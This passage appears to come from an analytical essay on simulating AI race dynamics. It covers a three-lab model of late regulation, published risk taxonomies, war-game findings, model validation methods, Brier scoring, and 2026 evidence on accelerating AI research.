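Two balancing loops produce the pattern. In one, C falls behind, cuts safety, grows faster, catches up and stops cutting. In the other, the gap between capability and safety knowledge grows, the regulator reacts, the labs raise their safety shares, and the gap grows more slowly. The rule is useless because C's loop finishes before the regulator's loop starts to work.

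The important loops in a large model are hard to find by eye. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) presents a way to calculate them. Each link gets a score for how much of the change in one variable comes from the change in another. In the first year of the three-lab model, capability rises by 9 and safety knowledge by 6, so the gap rises by 3. The link from capability to the gap scores $9/3 = 3$, and the link from safety knowledge scores $-6/3 = -2$. A loop's score at a given moment is the product of its link scores. A loop is dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in the model's stocks over a chosen period.

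The method also works for agent-based models if the modeller can write them as equations that the computer evaluates at known times. It works poorly for rules with a threshold, because a link from a variable that isn't changing scores zero. Lab C's safety share stays at 0.1 for four years, then jumps to 0.3 when C stops cutting. The catch-up loop would therefore score zero until the jump, even though C's low share does harm before then. Schoenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanging variable can still matter through its influence on other links. Removing the loop is more informative for a model like this one.

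One way to remove it is to start the labs equal, in which case none of them ever cuts safety. A more precise way is to keep the labs unequal but break the link between low safety and fast growth, so that C grows by 35% a year whatever its safety share. C then stays at 60% of the leader's capability and never stops cutting safety. The gap still passes 5 in year 2 and the two-year rule still takes effect in year 4, but the rule now halves that year's increase in the gap, from 8.0 to 4.0. So C's catching up makes the late rule useless, and without it there is still a danger but late regulation helps.

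### Changing the labs' rules

The table shows results for different values of the threshold below which a lab cuts safety, which was originally 75% of the leader's capability. The second column gives how many years C would cut safety without a regulator.

| Labs cut safety below | Years C cuts | Gap passes 5 | Two-year rule starts | Does the rule change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | Year 3 | Year 5 | No, nobody was cutting |
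| 65% | 2 | Year 2 | Year 4 | No, C stopped two years earlier |
| 75% | 4 | Year 2 | Year 4 | No, C has just stopped |
| 85% | 5 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Yes, it prevents two years of cuts |

At two of the four thresholds, the burst of cutting therefore ends before the rule starts. With a one-year delay, this would happen only at the 65% threshold. In general, the rule comes too late if C catches up before the regulator notices the problem and acts on it.

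The pattern disappears if the labs react to each other's behaviour instead of their position, as people tended to do in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. Suppose a lab cuts safety whenever any rival did so the year before. If no lab cuts at the start, none ever will. If C cuts in year 0, A and B cut in year 1, and from year 2 all three cut every year. The regulator still arrives in year 4, but its rule makes a large difference because the labs would otherwise have gone on cutting.

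The experiment also casts some doubt on C's four years of cutting safety. Its weak evidence that falling behind encourages Unsafe play applies when both players have just chosen Safe. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect of being behind was a slight decrease in Unsafe play. These results slightly support the idea that a lagging lab starts cutting safety, but not that it continues because it is still behind. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading these associations as causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

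The late-regulation pattern is therefore conditional. It needs labs that cut safety because they are behind and stop once they have caught up.

### Comparing the pattern with published lists

Whether a simulated pattern counts as a new risk depends a lot on which list of known risks you check. Chin surveys many of these lists and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One list has only four categories, and "AI race" is one of them, so almost anything that happens in a race model would count as known.

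Chin also describes risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether one party or several cause it, and whether it spreads to outsiders. In the late-regulation pattern, several parties cause harm unintentionally, and it could spread to outsiders. Six dimensions have two main values and the other has three, which makes 192 combinations. Most of these probably have no name, but the dimensions don't specify a mechanism, so finding an unnamed combination isn't a discovery.

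Some of the classifications are also debatable. Chin codes the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, but a biological attack would surely harm many people who had no part in it.

A better comparison is with work on *structural risk*, which concerns how AI and its social surroundings affect each other. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides it into three classes:

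- *Antecedent structural causes* are existing incentives or norms that make AI more dangerous. For example, a company in a race might release a model before testing it thoroughly.
- *Antecedent AI system causes* are cases in which the technology changes society. Recommendation algorithms may push people towards extreme content, and AI that could locate hidden nuclear weapons might weaken deterrence.
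- *Deleterious feedback loops* are cycles in which the danger feeds itself. Rivalry between states brings more public money into AI, which intensifies the race between companies, which in turn worries the states.

Lab C's behaviour belongs with the structural causes, because competition leads it to neglect safety. It is not a deleterious feedback loop in Kilian's sense, because such loops reinforce themselves, whereas C's catching up is a balancing loop. Kilian also notes that oversight bodies often respond slowly compared with AI development. Kilian's framework therefore already covers both parts of the late-regulation pattern.

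The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework is broad enough to fit nearly any pattern from a race model. This makes it little help in deciding which patterns are new. Kilian calls the division into classes a chicken-and-egg problem, because each kind of cause sets off the others, and mentions researchers who think most AI risks are structural.

### Kilian's plan for an index, simulations and war games

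Kilian proposes to measure these pressures with a structural risk index, which would work somewhat like the indices that companies use to judge a country's political stability. It would have four parts:

| Part | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Diffusion | How fast AI improves and how widely it spreads |
| Integration | How much businesses and armed forces adopt it |
| Policy | Whether governments and companies adopt good rules or resist them |
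| Dependence | How much people and organisations rely on AI |

Some of the data would come from existing statistics. Experts would have to judge the rest, such as press reports about military use. The analyst would then convert all the data to a common scale, for example from 1 to 10, and could combine the scores into a total for a country or the world.

Researchers would use the index to set starting values for an agent-based model, in which the agents could be people, companies, malicious actors or states. They would run the model hundreds or thousands of times under different rules and turn the results into scenarios. Officials, companies and military planners would then use these in war games to see which decisions work across the different scenarios.

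This is a proposal. Kilian has not calculated the index or run the simulations, so the plan has not yet produced any risk category.

The order of the steps makes sense, since simulations are easy to repeat and people in a war game can improvise. The total score is the weakest part. A country that scores 9, 9, 1 and 1 has the same average as one that scores 5 on all four measures, though the two could behave very differently in a simulation. Feeding the four scores into the model separately would be safer.

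### Patterns from 43 games

War games can also produce categories without a computer model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Usually, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

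Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Each then listed the behaviour that kept recurring, and together they sorted their lists into twelve clusters. Several of these are close to the late-regulation pattern:

- Governments usually react to problems from AI that companies have already released, and their policies come slowly.
- Companies close to the most advanced AI ignore safety until the very end, or try to get governments to pay for it.
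- Technology companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it a low priority internally.

Some governments in the games had the opposite timing problem: they took strong action on safety early and then turned to other goals. The three-lab model can't show this, because the regulator's rule never lapses once it is in force. If the rule could lapse, acting quickly might not be enough. With a one-year delay, the rule stops C from catching up and leaves it at 74% of the leader's capability, just below the threshold, so C would cut safety again as soon as the rule lapsed.

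Some other clusters could not arise in the three-lab model. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Players could do this because the game lets them propose almost any action, while lab C can only change its safety share.

However, the evidence is informal. The facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so the clusters rest partly on memory. They had also designed the game, and they compared notes over the years, so their three lists weren't independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. It is also hard to establish what caused a pattern, because nobody can replay a game with the same people and one loop removed.

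### A taxonomy built from scenarios

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines what could go wrong when many AI agents interact, and lists 17 risks in seven categories. Three of the risks come from examples of emergent behaviour, six from earlier research, and eight from two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare offices.

In the welfare scenario, an AI agent wrongly marks a claimant as high-risk. Other agencies' AI agents pick up the label and treat their agreement as confirmation. Officials then investigate people like the claimant more often and so find more violations, which seems to prove the label right. Eventually people stop trusting the welfare system and avoid it.

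Darius and colleagues base their scenario partly on real cases, such as SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. But they didn't simulate it, and a chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. They describe six stages, from the first evaluation to the fragmentation of society. If each of the five transitions had a 70% chance, the full chain would have only a 17% chance. A simulation could at least show which transitions matter most.

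Their categories don't always group risks by mechanism. "Limit Risks" are bad outcomes that a system settles into over time. They include AI models that get worse because they train on each other's output, and agents that all converge on the same harmful behaviour. These problems need different solutions, so by the definition used here they are separate categories. The decline in model quality would be a good category by itself because it has a clear feedback loop, the modeller can remove that loop by having people check the training data, and researchers can look for the decline in real models.

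Darius and colleagues say their list isn't comprehensive. None of its 17 risks is about a regulator that acts too late, so a modeller who checked only this list might think the late-regulation pattern was new, even though the *Intelligence Rising* clusters clearly include it.

The pattern is best described as a known kind of risk, in which policy lags behind a race. Economists worry about a similar delay when a government's stimulus arrives after a recession has ended. Full compliance can make the late rule look successful, but that doesn't make the pattern a new kind of risk.

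### A sign to look for

If this mechanism exists in reality, a lab would cut its safety work when it falls behind and restore it when it catches up. Full compliance on the day a rule takes effect would not be enough to show that pattern. The labs might never have cut safety work, as happens in the model when the threshold is 55%, or they might have improved it because they knew the rule was coming.

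To tell these explanations apart, an observer needs dated records from before anyone announced the rule. The number of weeks each lab spends testing a model before release may be the easiest to track, because outside testers know when they got access. The records would support the mechanism if testing time fell while a lab was behind and recovered when it caught up. If testing time recovered only after the announcement, the rule probably caused the recovery.

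### Does a simulation only return its assumptions?

Every simulation result follows from the model's rules, parameters and random draws. In that sense, a simulation can only return what somebody put into it, and a sceptic could argue that none of these steps matters for that reason.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game *Intelligence Rising* so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative. It is therefore not very surprising that governments usually fell behind in the games, and this result is weak evidence that real governments will.

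Another result is harder to explain this way. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew a lot about AI risk. However, the designers had given the teams conditions for winning, which may have made waiting unattractive.

The three-lab model has the same mixture. Presenting "lagging labs cut safety" as a finding would be circular, because it is one of the model's rules. But a modeller can know every rule without knowing what the rules imply together. For example, when the regulator has a two-year delay, raising the threshold from 75% to 85% makes labs quicker to cut safety, but the gap in year 4 falls from 21.9 to 19.0, where one would expect it to grow. This happens because Lab B now cuts safety too, but only in year 0, which pushes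 the gap past 5 a year earlier, so the regulator acts early enough to stop Lab C.

No single rule in the model contains this result, but it depends heavily on the exact gap at which the regulator reacts. The gap reaches only 5.4 in year 1, so if the regulator reacted at 5.5 instead of 5, its rule would arrive a year later and the gap in year 4 would be 24.5, which is larger than with the 75% threshold. Nobody can measure the gap that precisely, so the result is useless as a forecast.

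It may still be worth knowing that a large early lapse can bring help sooner than a small one that lasts. People can consider whether this is true of real regulators without believing any of the numbers. So the best reply to the sceptic is to report which assumptions each result needs and which would reverse it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests using simple models to generate hypotheses, then running more expensive simulations with language models as agents for greater realism. These simulations would test whether a pattern still appears when the agents have richer behaviour. They would not provide independent evidence about real labs, because language models were trained on a great deal of speculation about AI races and may reproduce it.

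### New to whom?

People who call a simulated pattern "new" may only mean that it surprised the modeller. That surprise is useful because it shows that the model's consequences weren't obvious to the person who built it. But an afternoon of reading may show that others have known about the pattern for years, as they have about late regulation.

Showing that a pattern is new to the published lists takes more work. The modeller must search for the mechanism under other names and in other fields, and even experts can disagree about the result. Darius and colleagues write that earlier research largely overlooked the risks they identified, but they also report significant overlap with an earlier study of systems with many AI agents.

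A simulation can't show that a mechanism is new, because that is a question about history. Kilian gives the example of unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which all sides had considered unthinkable until Germany began it and the others followed. If simulated labs abandon their safeguards one after another, the mechanism is therefore at least a century old, even if no list of AI risks includes it.

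The reverse can also happen. The list by Darius and colleagues includes AI models that get worse by training on each other's output, but this could not have happened before models produced text and images in bulk.

Learning that a mechanism is old often helps a regulator. If people have faced the same problem before, there is a record of what they tried and whether it worked.

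## Testing the model and judging its forecasts

A model can contain a real mechanism and still forecast badly if it gives that mechanism the wrong strength or leaves out a more important one. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, defines validation as establishing confidence that a model is useful for its purpose. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that no single test can establish that confidence. Barlas tests a model's structure first and its fit to data last, because a good fit means little if the equations contradict what people know about the system.

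### From units to data held back

The first test is whether the model's units are consistent. A modelling checklist from MIT OpenCourseWare also starts with this test and tells modellers to do it before running anything. Barlas adds that the units must match without a conversion factor that has no real-world meaning. The three-lab model fails this test because nobody can say how many units of safety knowledge offset one unit of capability.

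The next step is to test the model with extreme values, since it is often easier to say what a real system would do in extreme conditions than in ordinary ones. If chip production stops, computing capacity shouldn't grow. If being first is worth nothing, a lab shouldn't hurry because of its rivals. The three-lab model has trouble with this test as well, because it can produce a negative probability. When safety research is twice as productive, the gap between capability and safety knowledge falls to −12 by year 3. At 1 percentage point of risk per unit of gap, the chance of a disaster in the following year would be −12%.

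The modeller can test each part of a hybrid model separately by replacing the other part's output with historical data. The stock-and-flow part receives the labs' actual chip orders and has to reproduce the chip supply. The agents receive the actual supply and their rivals' actual releases, and have to reproduce the orders. Without this step, errors in the two parts can cancel out. If the stock-and-flow part makes chips too cheap and the agent part makes labs too reluctant to buy, the combined model may predict purchases correctly for years, then fail when a policy changes the price.

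The modeller then tests the coupled model. Each part should behave as it did alone when constants replace the links between them. Halving the time step of the linked model should change the results little. These checks are part of *verification*, which means testing whether the program does what the modeller intended. *Validation* means testing whether the results agree with the world. Brailsford and colleagues define it as agreement with data not used to build the model, and they name it as an area where hybrid modelling needs new methods.

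Some published hybrid models have been tested much less rigorously. Pessoa and colleagues write that their project model agrees well with expert understanding, "confirming" its validity. But a model built from what experts believe will usually agree with them. They reported this agreement even though the three-person team in their model never finished the sequential project.

Barlas recommends comparing a model with past data by looking at patterns, such as trends, peaks and time lags, more than at individual points. A technology race happens only once, and for a path that rises or peaks only once, Barlas considers standard statistical tools practically useless and suggests comparing the shapes by eye. Significance tests are good at showing that a model differs from reality, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the model is right, especially with only six data points, when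 almost any model would pass.

The last and hardest test is to predict data that the modeller held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for eight simple curves and four measures of AI capability. For each measure, it fits the curves to the data up to a cutoff, such as June 2024, and records their errors over the next six months. It then adds one more observation and repeats the process. On three of the four measures, progress had sped up rather than following a straight line. The best description was a pair of lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

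A race model should at least forecast better than these curves, which take an afternoon to fit. But a modeller who holds data back for testing may still know what it shows. Someone who builds a race model in late 2026 already knows that progress sped up, and will probably include a feedback loop that produces the same result. Only a forecast published before the event avoids this problem.

### Wrong models that fit the past

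Barlas's *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* demonstrates how little a good fit proves. Barlas built a model of an epidemic, treated it as the real world, and built three deliberately faulty models of it. In the "real" epidemic, people lose their immunity after a while, so the disease returns in waves about 32 months apart, and population growth makes the waves larger over time.

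One faulty model replaced births and deaths with a steady 23 immigrants a month. Another assumed lifelong immunity, which should end the waves, so Barlas tuned its population growth until enough new people arrived to bring them back. A third contained many small simplifications. All three matched the history well enough to pass the usual comparisons.

The models failed when Barlas changed the conditions. With fertility halved, the real waves kept their rhythm, but the gap between waves in the lifelong-immunity model grew from about 35 months to 60. With no population growth, the real waves continued, while that model produced only one outbreak. If nobody recovered, real cases would rise sharply and then decline as people died, but in the model with immigrants they continued to rise in long, mild cycles.

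A health ministry that trusted the lifelong-immunity model might conclude that a lower birth rate would make epidemics rarer. Comparing the model with the historical record couldn't reveal the error, because the record reflects only the combination of causes operating at the time, and a policy changes one of those causes.

### What anyone can measure

These tests need data, and an AI race supplies much more about some variables than others.

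| Variable | What exists in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Company totals | Little about what the chips do |
| Revenue and spending | Company accounts and outside estimates | Prices may not reflect value |
| Release dates | Public announcements | Labs have stronger models that they haven't released |
| Benchmark results | Long series for many models | Mostly mathematics and programming |
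| How much AI speeds up research | Staff surveys and one inside study | Few outsiders can check them |
| Safety effort | Counts of publications | Nothing reliable on staff or chips |
| Intentions | Policies and public statements | Companies can change them |

Even the better measures are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test on which models already score 94% can't show much more progress. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures on which it found accelerating progress mostly cover areas where a computer can check the answer. Labs can train models directly on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

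Outsiders can miss a change in the pace of progress because they see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's recent progress could be described as one jump with no change in speed afterwards if you looked only at its public models, but that its internal models rule this out.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made some of those internal data public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff into the company for eleven weeks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Race modellers therefore have the conclusion but lack most of the data they would need to calibrate the feedback loop behind it.

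Safety effort and intentions can't be observed directly, so a modeller has little choice but to try a range of values for them and forecast visible consequences, such as how long outside testers have with an AI model before its release. These forecasts can be tested, but the results won't reveal the hidden values, because a short testing period could come from haste, confidence or a shortage of testers.

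### Scoring a stated probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supplies an example by grading Todd's own past forecasts. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the score is

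$$(1 - 0.07)^2 \approx 0.86.$$

Most researchers would have done no better. In a survey from December 2024, the median answer for when this would happen was about 2054.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is $p$ and a forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance. A single bad score may be bad luck, since an event with a true chance of 7% happens about one time in fourteen.

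To score a simulation, the modeller has to turn its runs into probabilities. The share of runs in which an event happens counts as a forecast only once the modeller is willing to state it as one and be graded on it. The modeller can then check *calibration*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If events that occur in 80% of runs happen only half the time in reality, the modeller should move future forecasts for such events towards 50%.

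This invented example compares a hybrid model with a simple trend and with each of the hybrid's two parts. The stock-and-flow part doesn't represent individual labs, so it uses the trend's forecasts for questions about them, and the agent-based part uses the trend's forecast for chips. Suppose the chip supply doubles and the lead doesn't change hands. The last two columns give the average Brier score for each outcome of the third question.

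| Forecast | Chip supply doubles | Lead changes hands | A lab withholds a finished model | Score if one does | Score if none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trend | 80% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Stocks alone | 90% | 20% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Agents alone | 80% | 30% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid | 90% | 30% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The hybrid ranks first if a lab withholds a model and last if none does. Three questions are far too few to judge its forecasts, because a single company's decision can reverse the ranking.

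Showing that the hybrid forecasts better than the trend can take hundreds of questions. Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 70%, and the hybrid forecasts 70% while the trend forecasts 60%. The hybrid's expected score is better by only 0.01, and the difference on a single question varies by about 0.09 by chance. It would take roughly 340 independent questions for the hybrid's advantage to reach two standard errors. Questions about an AI race aren't independent, because a general acceleration affects revenue, benchmark scores and release dates together. For the next few years, scoring can probably identify a very bad race model but not the best of several decent ones.

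### What a model fitted to 2024 would have missed

The acceleration since 2024 is a hard test because few people expected it. Todd found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most over the previous eighteen months. AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. Todd had expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September.

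Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as similar to one from 10% to 12%, when it is a doubling and so as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A modeller working from older data would have made a similar mistake about the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but has doubled about every three and a half months in more recent models. Over two years, the old pace gives an elevenfold increase and the new one more than a hundredfold. METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it.

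EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times.

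METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up applies only to Anthropic. When METR included all developers' models, it got 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier progress looks too slow in the data, or because other labs tune their models more closely to the tests. A race modeller who applied Anthropic's speed-up to every lab could easily overstate the pace of the whole industry.

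Revenue growth provides rough evidence that modelling the labs separately would have helped. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth of the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year so far in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose.

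At the end of 2024, one modeller might forecast two companies' total revenue by extending its trend. A second modeller might assume that one company always triples its revenue and the other always multiplies it by ten, and choose their sizes so that the total matches 2024.

| | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in the total | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| Two separate companies | 3.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 17-fold |
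| What happened | 4.7-fold | 8-fold (yearly rate so far) | 38-fold |

Modeling the companies separately improves the forecast without adding a loop or decision rule, but the forecast is still too low by more than half. It also relies on a bold assumption for 2024, that a company will keep growing tenfold.

A stock-and-flow model could have produced the rest of the acceleration through a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. But modellers couldn't have determined the loop's strength from 2024 data, and part of the acceleration may have had another cause. Reasoning models were a new technique, and a race model has no stock from which a new technique would emerge. A fair test of a 2024 ensemble is therefore whether some of its runs included a doubling of the pace. A modeller could pass that test by making every range enormous, so they should also have to name something the ensemble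 ruled out.

Todd's evidence does not show that the fastest forecast is always the best, because it covers a period in which progress sped up, which favours fast forecasts. A forecast's accuracy also depends on which variable is checked. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Yet Todd reports that events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

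### The same acceleration with different causes

EconoTimes reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty and no decisive evidence. One model could use this estimate, while in another the whole acceleration could come from new training methods that people found. Both models would reproduce a pace 1.9 times the old one.

Suppose a government bans labs from using AI in their research. If the causes simply add up, the first model predicts that the pace falls to about 1.2 times the old pace, while the second predicts no change. Although the two models fit equally well, they would lead a government to opposite choices between this ban and some other measure.

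At least one other explanation also fits the data quite well. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's published points as a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the size of the model caused the jump, a limit on size might have prevented it. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but the public can't check much of the reasoning.

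Forecasters can separate such models by deriving other observable predictions from them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this for the first explanation. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing capacity for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates that they have to work roughly ten times as fast.

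In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as twelve. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought, although the estimates look like a successful prediction. METR (2026) had already objected in May to a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

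The prediction also varies widely with the assumed exponent, so the polls could have been cited as support for many different models. Suppose algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If progress rises with the square root of researchers' work (an exponent of 0.5), researchers need to be about 6 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas running out. With an exponent of 0.7, they need to be only about 4 times as fast, and with 0.3, about 21 times.

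### Exact numbers about poorly understood things

Critics of system dynamics have long complained that it gives guesses false precision. When a modeler enters a vague idea such as public anger as 0.4, the number starts to look like a measurement, and readers who see the resulting smooth curve forget that it is based on a guess.

The AI Safety Camp team that modelled a pause in AI development replied that their experience was the opposite. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined as soon as they had to calculate with them, and their list of things they didn't know grew as they built the model. They also distinguish being specific from being confident. A modeller can write "the regulator reacts when the gap passes 5" while thinking it very unlikely to be right. Critics can challenge that statement more easily than "regulators tend to be slow" because it is specific.

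This is a good defence of building a model, but the critics mostly worry about readers, such as a minister's adviser, who see a chart without having made the awkward choices behind it. The team's argument would cover these readers only if the chart also showed the uncertainty, which would require parameter tests that the team had not yet done.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a model is for. Some modellers want the output and treat the diagram of causes as a means of producing it. The AI Safety Camp team wants the causal story and uses the output mainly to check that the story is consistent. Barlas gives this view some support by holding that one equation that conflicts with known causes is enough to refute a model, however well its output matches the data.

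But a diagram can't show which loop dominates. The diagram of Richardson's arms race is the same whether the arsenals settle or grow without limit, and the same is true of the AI Safety Camp team's own small model. The team's advice that a mild transparency law may be worth more than it seems holds only if the law speeds up governments' responses *significantly*, and the diagram doesn't show how large the speedup would be.

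It seems reasonable to judge a model by how modellers use it. If they offer a diagram to organise research, they only need to be able to defend each arrow. If they recommend a policy, they have to show that the recommendation holds for every plausible strength of the feedback loops. If they forecast a date or a probability, someone should score the forecast against the outcome.

### Questions for a reader handed a forecast

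Someone who receives a forecast from a race model usually can't rerun the model, but they can answer most of these questions using only the written report and the author's replies to emails.

1. *What would count as being wrong, and when will we know?* A forecast that no event could contradict is a story about the future.
2. *Is that percentage a probability or a share of runs?* If it is a share of runs, ask who chose the ranges and what happens when they are wider.
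3. *Which inputs did somebody measure, which did the modeller fit, and which are guesses?* Safety effort will nearly always be a guess.
4. *What happens at the extremes?* Ask for the run in which being first is worth nothing. If the labs still race, find out why.
5. *Did each part work alone?* For a hybrid, also ask which result disappears when the modeller removes the agents or freezes the stocks.
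6. *Did it beat a straight line on data from after the model was finished?* Good agreement with the years used to build it is worth little.
7. *Has the modeller tried a different structure that fits equally well?* If the recommended policy changes, the data don't yet support it.
8. *What did its author forecast before, and how did that turn out?* One failure may be bad luck, but several misses in the same direction suggest that something is missing from the model.
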